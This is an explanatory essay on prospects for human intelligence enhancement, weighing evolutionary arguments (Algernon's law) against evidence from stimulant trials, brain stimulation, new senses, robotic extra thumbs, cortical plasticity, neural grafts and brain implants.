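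The rule applies only to "simple" and "major" enhancements, so it doesn't cover small gains or complicated sets of changes. Yudkowsky compared it to Murphy's law, which isn't always true but which every engineer should know. He also thought people could accept some of the drawbacks. In his main proposal, surgeons would stimulate an emotional centre in a child's brain so that one kind of reasoning gained neurons and developed at the expense of others. His main example of a person with this trade-off was himself, which is very weak evidence.

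Yudkowsky later disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, telling readers on his website to treat it as the work of a different person with the same name. That is a good reason not to attribute the essay's surgical plans to him today, but it doesn't show that the evolutionary argument is wrong. Other people have since developed the argument more carefully.

### When the old costs no longer matter

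Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn the law into a question about any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Someone who can't answer it should expect the enhancement to have a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg think there are three kinds of good answer: conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, people want something other than more descendants, or evolution had no way to produce the design.

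Food is their clearest example of changed conditions. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborn babies. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have made a person starve. Today, the brain of someone who eats 2,000 calories a day uses about 400 of them, so a brain that used 10% more energy would need about 40 extra calories a day, or half a slice of bread.

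Birth used to limit brain size too. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Caesarean sections have made a large head much less dangerous. Growing more of the brain after birth would have avoided the problem, but a longer childhood was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that slightly more brain growth in the womb, or slightly longer growth in infancy, would pass their test.

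It's less clear how much a larger brain would help. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. If brain size caused the whole correlation, a brain 1 SD larger than average would add 0.4 SD, or 6 IQ points. Reaching Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SD this way would take a brain 17.5 SD larger than average, nearly three times the normal size. Nobody knows whether the pattern would hold that far. More brain growth might be a reasonable way to gain a few points, but it would have to happen before or soon after birth, so it couldn't help anyone who is already an adult.

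The demands on the brain have changed as well. Our ancestors had to navigate by landmarks and notice predators, but they didn't need algebra. Bostrom and colleagues think that fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability to do formal mathematics, perhaps while weakening their sense of smell or navigation. Many people today would accept that tradeoff.

### When people want something else

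Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, but people often want other things, such as contraception. Nobody evolved a way to switch off their fertility at will because it would have left them with fewer descendants, so its absence is no reason to expect contraceptives to have a hidden drawback.

A more relevant example from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay is that people may have evolved a talent for explaining away the flaws in their own position, because winning an argument helped our ancestors even when they were wrong. He thought a switch to turn this talent off would add as much to intelligence as everything else in the essay combined. He and Soares now want something very similar from augmented researchers, who would have to notice when they were fooling themselves.

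Natural selection might well have left room to improve the brain by turning off self-deception, but nobody has found a way to do it. Self-deception may depend on the same memory and reasoning that people use to find good arguments, in which case no one could simply turn it off.

### When evolution couldn't get there

Evolution could never have given an animal a silicon chip, however useful one might have been. Other designs were theoretically possible but could be reached only through intermediate stages that were worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, and a surgeon can remove it in one step. But a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so natural selection may be unable to shrink it gradually to nothing.

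The same may be true of the brain. Several changes might be harmful individually and helpful only in combination, and evolution would be very unlikely to produce them all at once. A designer could plan the whole set, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 1996. But the designer would need to understand the brain extremely well, so this possibility is more useful to people who expect an advanced AI to design the changes than to people hoping for better drugs.

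A beneficial mutation may also not have had time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1% would take 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of the population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. The ability to digest milk as an adult has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35% of adults have it.

Hal Finney (2002), a programmer later known for his early work on Bitcoin, used this slowness to challenge the law itself. In an email to an online discussion group, he estimated that human intelligence had been evolving for about a million years, or 50,000 generations. Bacteria that reproduce every hour go through that many in about six years. He thought evolution could easily have missed some simple improvements in so few generations. He added that people could now tolerate many of the old drawbacks of a smarter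 brain, such as larger heads and slower development.

A rough calculation partly supports him. Each child is born with about 60 new mutations, and there are about 9 billion ways to change a single letter of human DNA. If 10,000 people were born into each generation, a common rough figure for our ancestors' breeding population, each change would have arisen about three times in 50,000 generations. Even helpful mutations usually disappear by chance while they are still rare. One that increased fitness by 1% would have about a 2% chance of surviving each time it arose. So any particular improvement of that size had less than a 10% chance of becoming established.

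But many different mutations can have the same effect. Hundreds of changes might make a particular gene more active, and any one of them would have been enough. So although Finney's objection is strong against the claim that evolution tested every specific change, it is weak against the claim that evolution tested turning the brain's main chemical signals up and down, which is what most drugs do.

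### Why more of a good thing can be worse

Even a brain with plenty of food has limited space and time, so more of one ability can mean less of another. Suppose a brain divides 100 units of tissue between two abilities, and each ability grows with the square root of its share. An even split gives each a score of 7.1. Moving to 80 and 20 raises the first score to 8.9 and lowers the second to 4.5, so the loss is larger than the gain. The change would hurt someone who needed both abilities equally but help someone whose work depended almost entirely on the first. Yudkowsky had this sort of tradeoff in mind.

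The losses may be hard to predict. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, a man whose memory seemed to have no limit. Most people recognise a friend partly by forgetting details that don't matter, but Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at remembering faces because each change of expression made a face look different to him.

A single ability can also be set too high. For example, a researcher might look for ideas on one topic and then move to another, losing 5 minutes with each switch. Ideas on any topic come more and more slowly the longer she works on it.

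| Minutes on each topic | Ideas found on that topic | Ideas per hour, including switching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 42 |
| 10 | 12 | 48 |
| 20 | 16 | 38 |
| 40 | 18 | 24 |

In this invented example, a drug that doubled her persistence would help if she usually gave up after 5 minutes. If she already stopped at 10, it would make her less productive, even though she might feel that she was concentrating better than ever. The same drug could therefore help a distractible person and harm someone who was already doing well.

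Frustration seems to help people decide when to stop using one method and try another. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a digger wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow and inspects the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again. One experimenter saw a wasp do this forty times. A person would get annoyed and try something else. Yudkowsky wanted to remove the boredom and burnout that stop people working, but he realised that the same feelings might help them find a better method.

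### What stimulants do for healthy people

The law is easiest to test with methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine and modafinil, because many healthy people already take these drugs to think better. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention disorders and modafinil for sleep disorders.

The evolutionary case for these drugs is mixed. Bostrom and colleagues think methylphenidate and amphetamine might suit modern life, because they help people focus on one thing, though with less awareness of their surroundings. Such narrow focus would have been dangerous when predators were about, but it is useful in an office. They are more cautious about modafinil, which lets people sleep less. Sleep does more than save energy, in ways nobody fully understands, so someone who sleeps less may lose something important.

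The benefits of smart drugs for healthy people are small and inconsistent. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2018 article on chess players and smart drugs, describes a meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues of randomised trials of methylphenidate. Although people take the drug mainly to concentrate, the meta-analysis found no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, which includes planning and self-control. It did find some effect on memory.

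The evidence is strongest for memory. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine both help healthy people learn, though the benefit appears mostly in tests given after a delay. The drugs may therefore help the brain store what it has learned. That could help a student before an exam, but remembering more of a list is very different from solving harder problems.

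The evidence on planning is contradictory. *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students*, a 2021 systematic review, cites work that found better memory and planning with methylphenidate, while the chess article cites experiments that found no effect on planning. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, a 2016 trial, tested a wide range of doses and found no effect on any of the many mental abilities it measured. Some participants had nearly full marks on the attention tests, which left little room to detect an improvement. Methylphenidate did make participants feel better, which may help explain why people believe it works.

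Modafinil has a similar problem. It keeps tired people awake, but in studies of prolonged sleep loss it didn't restore their attention or executive function. In some trials, people who took it rated their performance higher than their results justified. This effect could make the drug do more harm than good for a researcher whose worst mistake would be false confidence in a plan to make AI safe.

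### More effort, worse results

Most of these trials used short tests of one ability at a time. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, which is closer to a difficult everyday decision. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit.

The obvious choice can easily be wrong. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are a 6-kilogram radio worth £12 and two 5-kilogram lamps worth £9 each. The radio is worth most, both in total and per kilogram, but it leaves no room for a lamp, and the two lamps together are worth £18. With more items, people have to try many combinations and decide which ones to explore further.

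Bowman and colleagues compared methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine) and modafinil with a placebo. People on the drugs spent more time on each problem and made more moves, but the items they packed were worth less in total. Their chance of finding the best solution, about 50%, didn't fall significantly, so the drugs seem to have reduced the total value mainly when people missed that solution. People also achieved less for their effort.

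On the drugs, people whose effort had been above average in quality tended to fall below average, and those who had been below average tended to rise above it. Chance alone would move extreme scorers back towards the average, but not normally past it. Bowman and colleagues attribute the reversal to more random searching, which differs somewhat from the excess persistence of the invented researcher above. The practical result is similar, because people who were already good at the task had the most to lose.

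These results count against using today's stimulants to make the ablest researchers more able. But they come from one kind of puzzle, and the extra motivation might still help a scientist who has a tedious week of data to check. The results also don't prove Algernon's law. Chemists developed these three attention and sleep medicines for purposes other than raising intelligence, so there is little reason to expect them to represent every possible drug.

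### Currents and magnetic pulses

A non-invasive stimulation device can act on one part of the brain for a few minutes and then stop. Evolution could make neurons more or less excitable in general, but it couldn't provide a machine that someone switches on for a particular task. Stimulation might therefore have a better chance, but it would have to improve on the adjustments the brain already makes to its own activity from moment to moment.

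So far there is little sign that electrical brain stimulation can reliably improve cognition. Results depend heavily on details such as where the electrodes go and how strong the current is, and some procedures have made people's thinking worse. Researchers still disagree about whether stimulation can produce any meaningful cognitive gain. If small changes to the procedure can turn a benefit into a loss, a good result in one laboratory is weak evidence that a headset would help people at home.

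Some reported gains fit the idea of a trade-off. Experiments with magnetic pulses suggest that quieting certain brain areas can give healthy people a little of the skill seen in savants, who are exceptionally good at one thing and often poor at others. If the results hold up, the gain would still mean exchanging one ability for another.

### Which routes the law counts against

The law is most convincing where a treatment makes a simple change that evolution could have made in many ways.

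| Route | Why people might not already have the benefit | How strongly the law counts against a large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that turn a brain signal up or down | Few good answers, except where modern work needs a different balance | Strongly |
| Stimulation through the skull | Evolution couldn't supply a device for a particular task | Fairly strongly |
| More brain growth before or after birth | Food was scarce and birth was dangerous | Weakly |
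| Selecting or editing many genes | Useful variants exist but haven't all come together in one person | Weakly |
| Implants and grafted neurons | Evolution couldn't add chips, or new wiring to an adult brain | Weakly, if they add something the brain couldn't grow |
| A planned redesign or an emulation | Evolution couldn't make many linked changes at once or move a mind into software | Hardly at all |

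This ordering is a problem for people who want results soon, because the treatments an adult could take soonest have the strongest evolutionary argument against them, while the routes with the most room for improvement need either a new generation of children or much better technology. The ordering supports Benson-Tilsen's low opinion of drugs. It also gives people who would wait for advanced AI a reason to think that the AI would still have improvements to make.

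But a new tool isn't automatically exempt from the law. Bostrom and colleagues point out that to be exempt, it must provide a benefit that evolution couldn't have produced by any method. No brain could have grown a memory chip, for example, but brains could probably have evolved to remember more by using neurons. If they forget because forgetting is useful, someone with a chip that gave them perfect memory might have the same trouble with faces that Shereshevsky did.

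## Whether a brain can take on new senses and new limbs

Evolution could never have given people an infrared camera or a thumb that they control with their toes, so Algernon's law is a weak objection to either. But such additions are useful only if the brain can learn to use them, which researchers have been testing for more than fifty years.

Three kinds of change to the senses are easy to confuse. Substitution sends the information from one sense through another, as when a blind person feels a picture on their skin. Widening lets an existing sense detect more, for example by adding an extra colour pigment to the eye. Addition supplies information that no human sense provides, such as the direction of north.

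### Substituting one sense for another

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a dental chair that let blind people feel what a television camera was pointing at. The back of the chair held a grid of 400 small vibrating pins, and each pin vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. Six blind volunteers learned to tell vertical, horizontal and slanted lines apart, and then to recognise everyday objects such as a cup and a telephone. Once they had practised enough with aiming the camera themselves, they felt that the objects were in front of them rather than on their backs.

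The picture was very coarse, since 400 pins replaced an optic nerve with about a million fibres. Touch was a good substitute because the brain already uses signals from the skin to work out where things are in relation to one another. The volunteers had to learn what the patterns meant, but they could already sense patterns by touch.

Unlike Bach-y-Rita, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues changed the brain's wiring directly. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a review by the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023), discusses their experiments on ferrets. In one-day-old ferrets, Sur's team redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the relay that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light and had patches of cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does.

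In a later experiment, ferrets with this rewiring on one side of the brain learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They could still detect the lights after researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on that side. They mostly failed once the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so they had been using it to detect the lights. This is the strongest evidence that one part of the cortex can take over a job from another, but the ferrets only had to notice a light. They also had the surgery while their brains were still forming, so the experiment is little evidence of what an adult brain could do.

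### Widening an existing sense

Male squirrel monkeys have only two of the three colour pigments that most people have, and can't tell red from green. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and their colleagues used a virus to carry the human gene for the missing pigment into the retinas of two adult males. The monkeys already knew how to earn juice by touching a coloured patch among grey dots on a screen. About 20 weeks after the injection, they began to find patches in colours they had always missed, and they kept the ability for more than two years.

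The experiment shows that an adult brain can use a colour signal it didn't grow up with, but the brain may not have had to change much. The monkeys could already compare signals from two kinds of colour receptor, and the new pigment may have split that comparison into two. Many female squirrel monkeys also have three pigments naturally, so the species' brain can evidently process their signals.

Progress in people has been slower. *Dyschromatopsia*, a review from January 2024, found still no effective treatment for red-green colour blindness. Gene therapy has had some success with a rarer condition in which the cones, the cells that detect colour, don't work from birth. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports on four treated children aged 10 to 15, two of whom showed strong signs of new cone signals in the visual cortex. This is treatment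 rather than enhancement, but it suggests that a visual pathway can still work when its first input arrives after ten years or more.

*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that took healthy adults beyond the normal range of human colour. People have three types of cone, called S, M and L, and any natural light that excites the M cones also excites some of the others. To excite only the M cones, the researchers mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each volunteer's eye, tracked the eye's movements with infrared light, and fired tiny laser pulses at individual M cones.

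All five volunteers saw an extraordinarily intense blue-green, which the team named "olo". Even the purest ordinary light was too pale to match it, so the volunteers had to add white to olo before the two looked the same. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones off target, the volunteers saw only the laser's normal colour.

The volunteers didn't have to learn to see olo, so the visual system could interpret a combination of signals it had never received. But they described it in familiar terms, such as "teal" and "green, a little blue". They saw a stronger version of a known colour rather than one unrelated to any they knew. The patch was only about twice as wide as a full moon, they had to look slightly to one side of it, and roughly two-thirds of the captured light still reached neighbouring cones. Three of the five volunteers had co-written the paper, although they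 didn't know which condition they were seeing.

Fong and colleagues suggest using the same system's lasers to stimulate a colour-blind person's cones as if some of them contained a third pigment. Unlike the squirrel monkeys, the person could then describe what they saw.

Other engineers hope to extend vision into the infrared. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision*, published in 2026, describes a material that turns infrared light into blue light. The material produced electrical currents in neurons containing a light-sensitive protein when it was placed under them. The experiment didn't test whether a person or an animal could see anything.

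### Adding a sense

In 2013 Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis gave rats a sense of infrared light, which rats can't normally see. A detector on each rat's head controlled electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. The rats had already learned to get water by going to whichever port lit up. When the researchers switched the ports to infrared, the rats at first scratched their faces, as though something had brushed their whiskers. After about four weeks of practice, they swept their heads from side to side to find the source and usually chose the right port.

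With an improved version of the device, rats learned to choose among four ports in only about four days. In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (2017), Thomson, Zea and colleagues then sent the infrared signals to the visual cortex instead. Rats that had practised a similar task with visible light typically learned the infrared version on their first day. This speed depended on the earlier practice, so the rats were probably reusing a skill they already had.

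These are the clearest demonstrations that an adult mammal can use a signal its species never had, without losing an old sense. But the rats could sense only roughly where an infrared source was, which is much less information than they get from visible light through their eyes.

The best-known human experiments use a belt built by Peter König's group at the University of Osnabrück. It has a ring of small motors, and only the motor facing north vibrates. In the first study, published in 2005, four people wore the belt for six weeks. Two of them said it had profoundly changed how they perceived space, while the other two noticed much less. In a later study, nine people wore a belt for seven weeks, and some again reported a new sense of where places lay in relation to one another.

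Wearers knew what the belt was supposed to do, so their expectations may explain some of these reports. They may also have become so used to reading a compass through their skin that they stopped noticing the vibration, so the reports don't show that the brain developed a new sense of direction like a pigeon's.

### A sixth finger and a third thumb

About one person in 500 is born with extra fingers or toes, often incomplete ones that surgeons remove. *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands* (Mehring, Akselrod and colleagues, 2019) studied a 17-year-old and his 52-year-old mother, who each had a complete extra finger between the thumb and the index finger of both hands. Scans of the son showed that his extra finger had its own muscles, tendons and nerves. Moving it also produced a different pattern of brain activity from moving any other finger.

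Both could move the extra finger independently, and they moved their hands as fast as five-fingered people did. They also practised a video game that required six keys, which most people would need two hands to play. They learned it as quickly with six fingers of the right hand as with five fingers of that hand and one of the left.

So a human brain can control an extra limb without obvious deficits. But the study covered only two closely related people and scanned only one of their brains, and small deficits would have been easy to miss. Their brains had also developed with the extra finger since before birth.

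The designer Dani Clode built the Third Thumb for adults with ordinary hands. It is a robotic thumb that straps to the side of the palm opposite the natural one. Pressing down with the right big toe moves it across the hand, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. In *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) tested it on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. Only four couldn't wear or control it, and about 98% of the visitors moved pegs or foam objects with it in their first minute of use. Young children found it harder, and performance declined with age among people over 34, but men and women did equally well.

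This shows that the Thumb is easy to start using, but not that it is useful, because nobody compared the visitors with people who did the same tasks without it.

A smaller study did make that comparison. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (2021), Kieliba, Clode and colleagues had 20 people use the Thumb for five days, in training and at home, for a total of about three hours a day. Another 11 wore a version that didn't move. By the end, the Thumb users could touch its tip to their own fingertips more accurately, even blindfolded. They could also stack wooden blocks with it while doing sums, with no significant loss of performance. But on most tasks they did worse than the people who had only their five fingers. The exceptions were tasks in which the Thumb held something steady and left the fingers free, such as stirring a cup.

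Kieliba and colleagues also scanned people before and after the training. Each person moved one finger at a time, and the researchers measured how different the resulting patterns of brain activity were. After five days with the Thumb, the patterns for the fingers of the right hand had become more alike, while those for the left hand had not. People couldn't wear the Thumb in the scanner, so the scans showed a change in the brain's map of the natural hand but couldn't show where the brain represented the Thumb.

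The evidence for this change is fairly weak. The control group's map didn't change significantly, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant either. Twelve users were scanned again 7 to 10 days after training, and their maps seemed to have moved at least partly back, though twelve people were too few to be sure. Nobody knows whether the change was harmful, because the tests of finger control were inconclusive. People who need precise finger control at work, such as surgeons, would want to know this before using a Third Thumb there.

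Thumb users came to feel that the device was part of their body, but people can feel this without controlling anything. In *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm*, Guterstam, Petkova and Ehrsson (2011) placed a rubber right hand beside each volunteer's real one. Volunteers felt as if they had two right hands, and their skin showed signs of stress when the researchers threatened the rubber one.

### What an extra limb has to borrow

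The six-fingered son had extra muscles and nerves for his extra finger. An adult who straps on a robotic thumb has no extra muscles or nerves for it, so the commands must come from something the body already uses. In 2021 Giulia Dominijanni and colleagues called this the neural resource allocation problem.

Users control the Third Thumb with their big toes, which works while they are sitting or standing but not while they are walking. Controlling it with another muscle would leave them less free to use that muscle for its normal purpose. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* similarly reports that people using another device produced new patterns of muscle activity, but had to do so with the muscles that already moved their hands.

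Reading commands directly from the brain would free the toes, but the neurons that could steer a third arm already help to do something else. The user would have to produce a separate signal for the third arm while moving both natural arms normally. In 2018 Christian Penaloza and Shuichi Nishio asked 15 people to balance a ball on a board with their hands while using electrodes on the scalp to make a robotic arm grasp a bottle. Only about half of them were good at doing both at once.

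Using the extra limb also takes attention, and the user needs some way to feel where it is. It is therefore worth having only when it is more useful than what the user gives up for it. A factory worker who stands still all day might be willing to give up the use of two toes for a third thumb, but a waiter, who walks all day, would not.

### How much an adult cortex can change

Many neuroscientists believe that the cortex can reorganise itself, so that an area that has lost its normal input takes on a new function. If so, a brain might make room for a new sense or limb in much the same way. Makin and Krakauer argue that this kind of reorganisation doesn't happen at any age. They accept that practice strengthens and weakens existing connections, but deny that an area can take on a function it had no capacity for.

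Part of their case is that the usual way of drawing brain maps can be misleading. Researchers label each patch of cortex by its strongest response, so a patch with a response of 10 to a touch on the index finger and 6 to a touch on the middle finger is labelled "index". If an anaesthetic numbs the index finger, the label changes to "middle", because 6 is now the strongest response. The middle finger seems to have taken over the patch, but the patch's response to it hasn't changed. One team found such an apparent takeover after numbing a finger, then got the same map from their earlier scans by leaving that finger out of the comparison.

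The brain also seems to keep its original layout for a long time. Decades after losing a hand, amputees who try to move it can still activate an orderly map of its fingers. When surgeons remove dense cataracts from children who were born blind, some as old as 12, the children can see something straight away and are fooled by visual illusions. This would be surprising if hearing and touch had taken over their visual cortex.

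Makin and Krakauer think that when a brain area does respond to a new kind of input, it keeps doing its old job. In cats deafened soon after birth, an area that normally locates sounds helps locate things the cat can see. When researchers cooled this area to switch it off, the cats could no longer locate objects properly on one side. But switching off an ordinary visual area also made them fail, so the auditory area was assisting vision and couldn't replace it.

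The opposing view has some good evidence. Marina Bedny argued in 2017 that human cortex is able, at birth, to take on a wide range of unrelated functions. Her evidence was that the visual areas of people born blind respond to language and arithmetic. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors that blind people made when reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer reply that the pulses also affect other parts of the brain, and that the experiments on language and arithmetic have other explanations. These are fair reasons for caution, but they don't show that the visual cortex of blind people does nothing new.

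There is some evidence that adult brains can also change. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* describes paralysed patients whose surgeons moved a tendon so that an elbow-bending muscle could close the hand. As the patients learned the new movement, the brain activity for that muscle shifted towards the hand area. But few patients took part, and they were using the muscle to grip, which the hand area already controlled.

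A 2026 review of facial paralysis, *Beyond motor recovery*, still describes rapid and lasting reorganisation of the motor cortex, and notes that larger changes go with worse symptoms. But worse symptoms could cause the larger changes, or nerve damage could cause both. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) found that amputees' pain in their missing limbs didn't depend on cortical reorganisation, which researchers had previously thought caused it.

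The most direct test so far supports Makin and Krakauer. In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and their colleagues reported on three people scanned before a planned arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The brain's map of the missing hand and the neighbouring map of the lips had barely changed. The sample was small, but the study compared each person's brain before and after amputation, which earlier studies of amputees had not done.

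Both sides could accept most of the successes with new senses and limbs. Touch on the back can substitute for vision because both carry information about where things are, and the rats learned to use infrared fastest when the task resembled one they knew. An adult brain seems to learn to use a new signal well when it suits an existing skill, but there is much less reason to expect this when it doesn't. Makin and Krakauer themselves warn that opportunities for augmentation "may be more limited than previously envisaged".

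### Grafted human neurons

If existing cortex can't take on a very different job, surgeons might one day add more of it. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford grafted human brain organoids, small balls of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, into the touch cortex of newborn rats. The rats had weak immune systems, so they didn't reject the grafts. Over several months, blood vessels grew into the grafts, and each graft expanded to fill about a third of one side of the rat's brain.

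Some of the human neurons fired when the researchers moved the rat's whiskers, so signals were reaching the graft. To test whether the graft could also influence behavior, the team made the human neurons sensitive to blue light. They gave thirsty rats water when blue light activated those neurons, and within about two weeks the rats had learned to lick for water in response, which showed that it could. The team looked for damage to memory and movement and found none, but they didn't show that the extra tissue made the rats better at anything.

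Newborn brains are still forming connections, so grafted tissue can join them unusually easily. But in 2023 a group at the University of Pennsylvania grafted human brain organoids into adult rats with damage to the visual cortex. Three months later, some of the human neurons responded to lights and patterns shown to the rats. The result is encouraging for people who have lost brain tissue to a stroke or an injury, but the graft replaced part of the visual cortex, so the right nerve fibres were already nearby.

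Surgeons have begun to graft neurons into people as well. In a trial published in 2025, 12 patients with Parkinson's disease received cells that make dopamine, the chemical their brains lacked. The cells survived and caused no serious harm over 18 months. But dopamine cells can help by releasing the chemical throughout a region, while a working area of cortex needs precise connections to many other areas.

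### How far this is from a new cortical area

No published experiment has given a healthy animal an extra area of cortex that let it do something new. The Stanford grafts come closest, but they had no particular function and grew in newborn rats. A rat's whole cortex has roughly 30 million neurons and a person's has about 16 billion, so a useful extra area in a person might have to be much larger than any graft so far.

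A grafted brain area would also need a suitable internal layout and long connections to the right places. Makin and Krakauer argue that what an area does depends heavily on these connections, and organoids form only crude versions of both. The patient would face brain surgery and perhaps years of drugs to prevent rejection, and a badly connected graft could cause seizures. An advanced AI might design a better area than people could, but the tissue would still have to grow in a living brain and learn to work with the rest of it.

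A new sense that relies on existing cortex is much closer. Someone could wear a compass belt today, and a surgeon could in principle give a volunteer something like the rats' infrared implant. But few healthy people would accept brain surgery for it when a hand-held infrared camera works better.

### Whether more senses would make people more intelligent

Being born blind or deaf doesn't by itself make people less intelligent, so gaining a new sense probably wouldn't make them much more intelligent. There is similar evidence from other animals. Mantis shrimps have about 12 types of colour receptor, four times as many as people, but in experiments they were worse than people at telling similar colours apart. They seem to lack the brain circuits to compare all those signals closely.

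A new sense could still make someone better at a particular job. A firefighter who could feel heat through a wall would make better decisions. But the advantage would come from having more information, and instruments already provide most of what new senses would. Astronomers have studied radio waves for decades without being able to sense them.

Sensing something directly might add a little more than this, because people who live with a signal all day could notice patterns they would never look for on a screen, as the compass-belt wearers did when they began to feel how places fitted together. But an astronomer who could feel radio waves would still have to reason about them with the same memory and attention, and the constant signal would compete for that attention.

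In 2013 a team at the University of Rochester grafted human glial cells, which support neurons and influence their connections, into newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice, including which sound came before a shock and how to get out of a maze. Because the graft improved learning rather than adding a sense or limb, the experiment is better evidence that intelligence can be augmented than experiments with infrared sensing or extra thumbs. But the human cells may have helped because they work better than mouse cells, in which case the same graft might not help people, who already have human glial cells.

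## What brain implants can add to thinking

A brain implant could make a healthy person more capable by speeding up communication with machines or by helping the brain itself remember and reason better. Engineers have made rapid progress on communication. The evidence that implants improve memory or reasoning is much thinner, and all of it comes from patients.

### From spikes to commands

Neurons signal by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode can pick up the spikes of a neuron about a tenth of a millimetre away. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement and stays active when a paralysed person tries to move.

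A program called a decoder turns the spikes into commands. Suppose a neuron normally fires 20 times a second, but 30 times when the person tries to move right and 10 times when they try to move left. A second neuron does the same for up and down. If the first is firing 30 times a second and the second 20, the decoder moves the cursor right. Real neurons are much noisier, so engineers combine signals from many neurons and train the decoder on recordings of the person attempting known movements.

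Some movements are easier to decode than others. The Simons Foundation's *Cracking the Neural Code in Humans* (2022) describes a paralysed man who imagined writing letters by hand while electrodes recorded about 200 neurons. He produced 90 characters a minute, more than twice the previous record for electrodes inside the cortex. Writing a letter involves more complex brain activity than drawing a straight line, so the decoder had more information to work with.

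Sending signals into the brain is cruder, because an electrode's current makes many nearby neurons fire together, whereas neurons naturally fire with their own timing. It can still be useful. In 2021 a team at the University of Pittsburgh stimulated a paralysed man's touch cortex whenever his robotic hand met an object. His median time to move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. Current speech implants offer no such feedback, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review.

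### Moving a cursor

Engineers often measure cursor control in bits per second. Choosing the right square on a grid of 900 conveys about 9.8 bits, so someone who does this once a second without mistakes scores about 9.8 bits per second.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 11.32 bits a second, beating its previous record of 10.39. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, and that Neuralink published this result itself. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). If the figures are comparable, the best implant users are now slightly faster than a typical mouse user. That is remarkable for someone who can't move their hands, but an able-bodied person would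 gain very little speed from an implant.

Neuralink has also made its implants less tedious to use. The signals drift from day to day, so participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders. The company trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, and some participants now need only about 10 minutes a week.

### Turning attempted speech into text

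The most thorough test of a speech implant involves a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report that he used an implant with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours. Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder estimated which speech sound he was trying to make. A language model then chose the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

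He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated about 53% of his sentences as exactly right straight away and corrected another 13%. Most of the rest were close enough to understand.

Neuralink reported a faster result in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. But this was one person, and the company hadn't published a peer-reviewed paper or said what the test involved.

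| Test | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experiments published in 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Card and colleagues, speaking aloud | 31 | Under 1% | 125,000 |
| Card and colleagues, mouthing silently | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink, one participant | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

Brain implants' errors have fallen much more than their speed has risen. For comparison, people type about 36 words a minute on a smartphone and speak about 160 in conversation, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review.

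Typing by attempted finger movements is slower but very accurate. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* reports that a man with a spinal cord injury reached 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words, with 1.6% of the words wrong.

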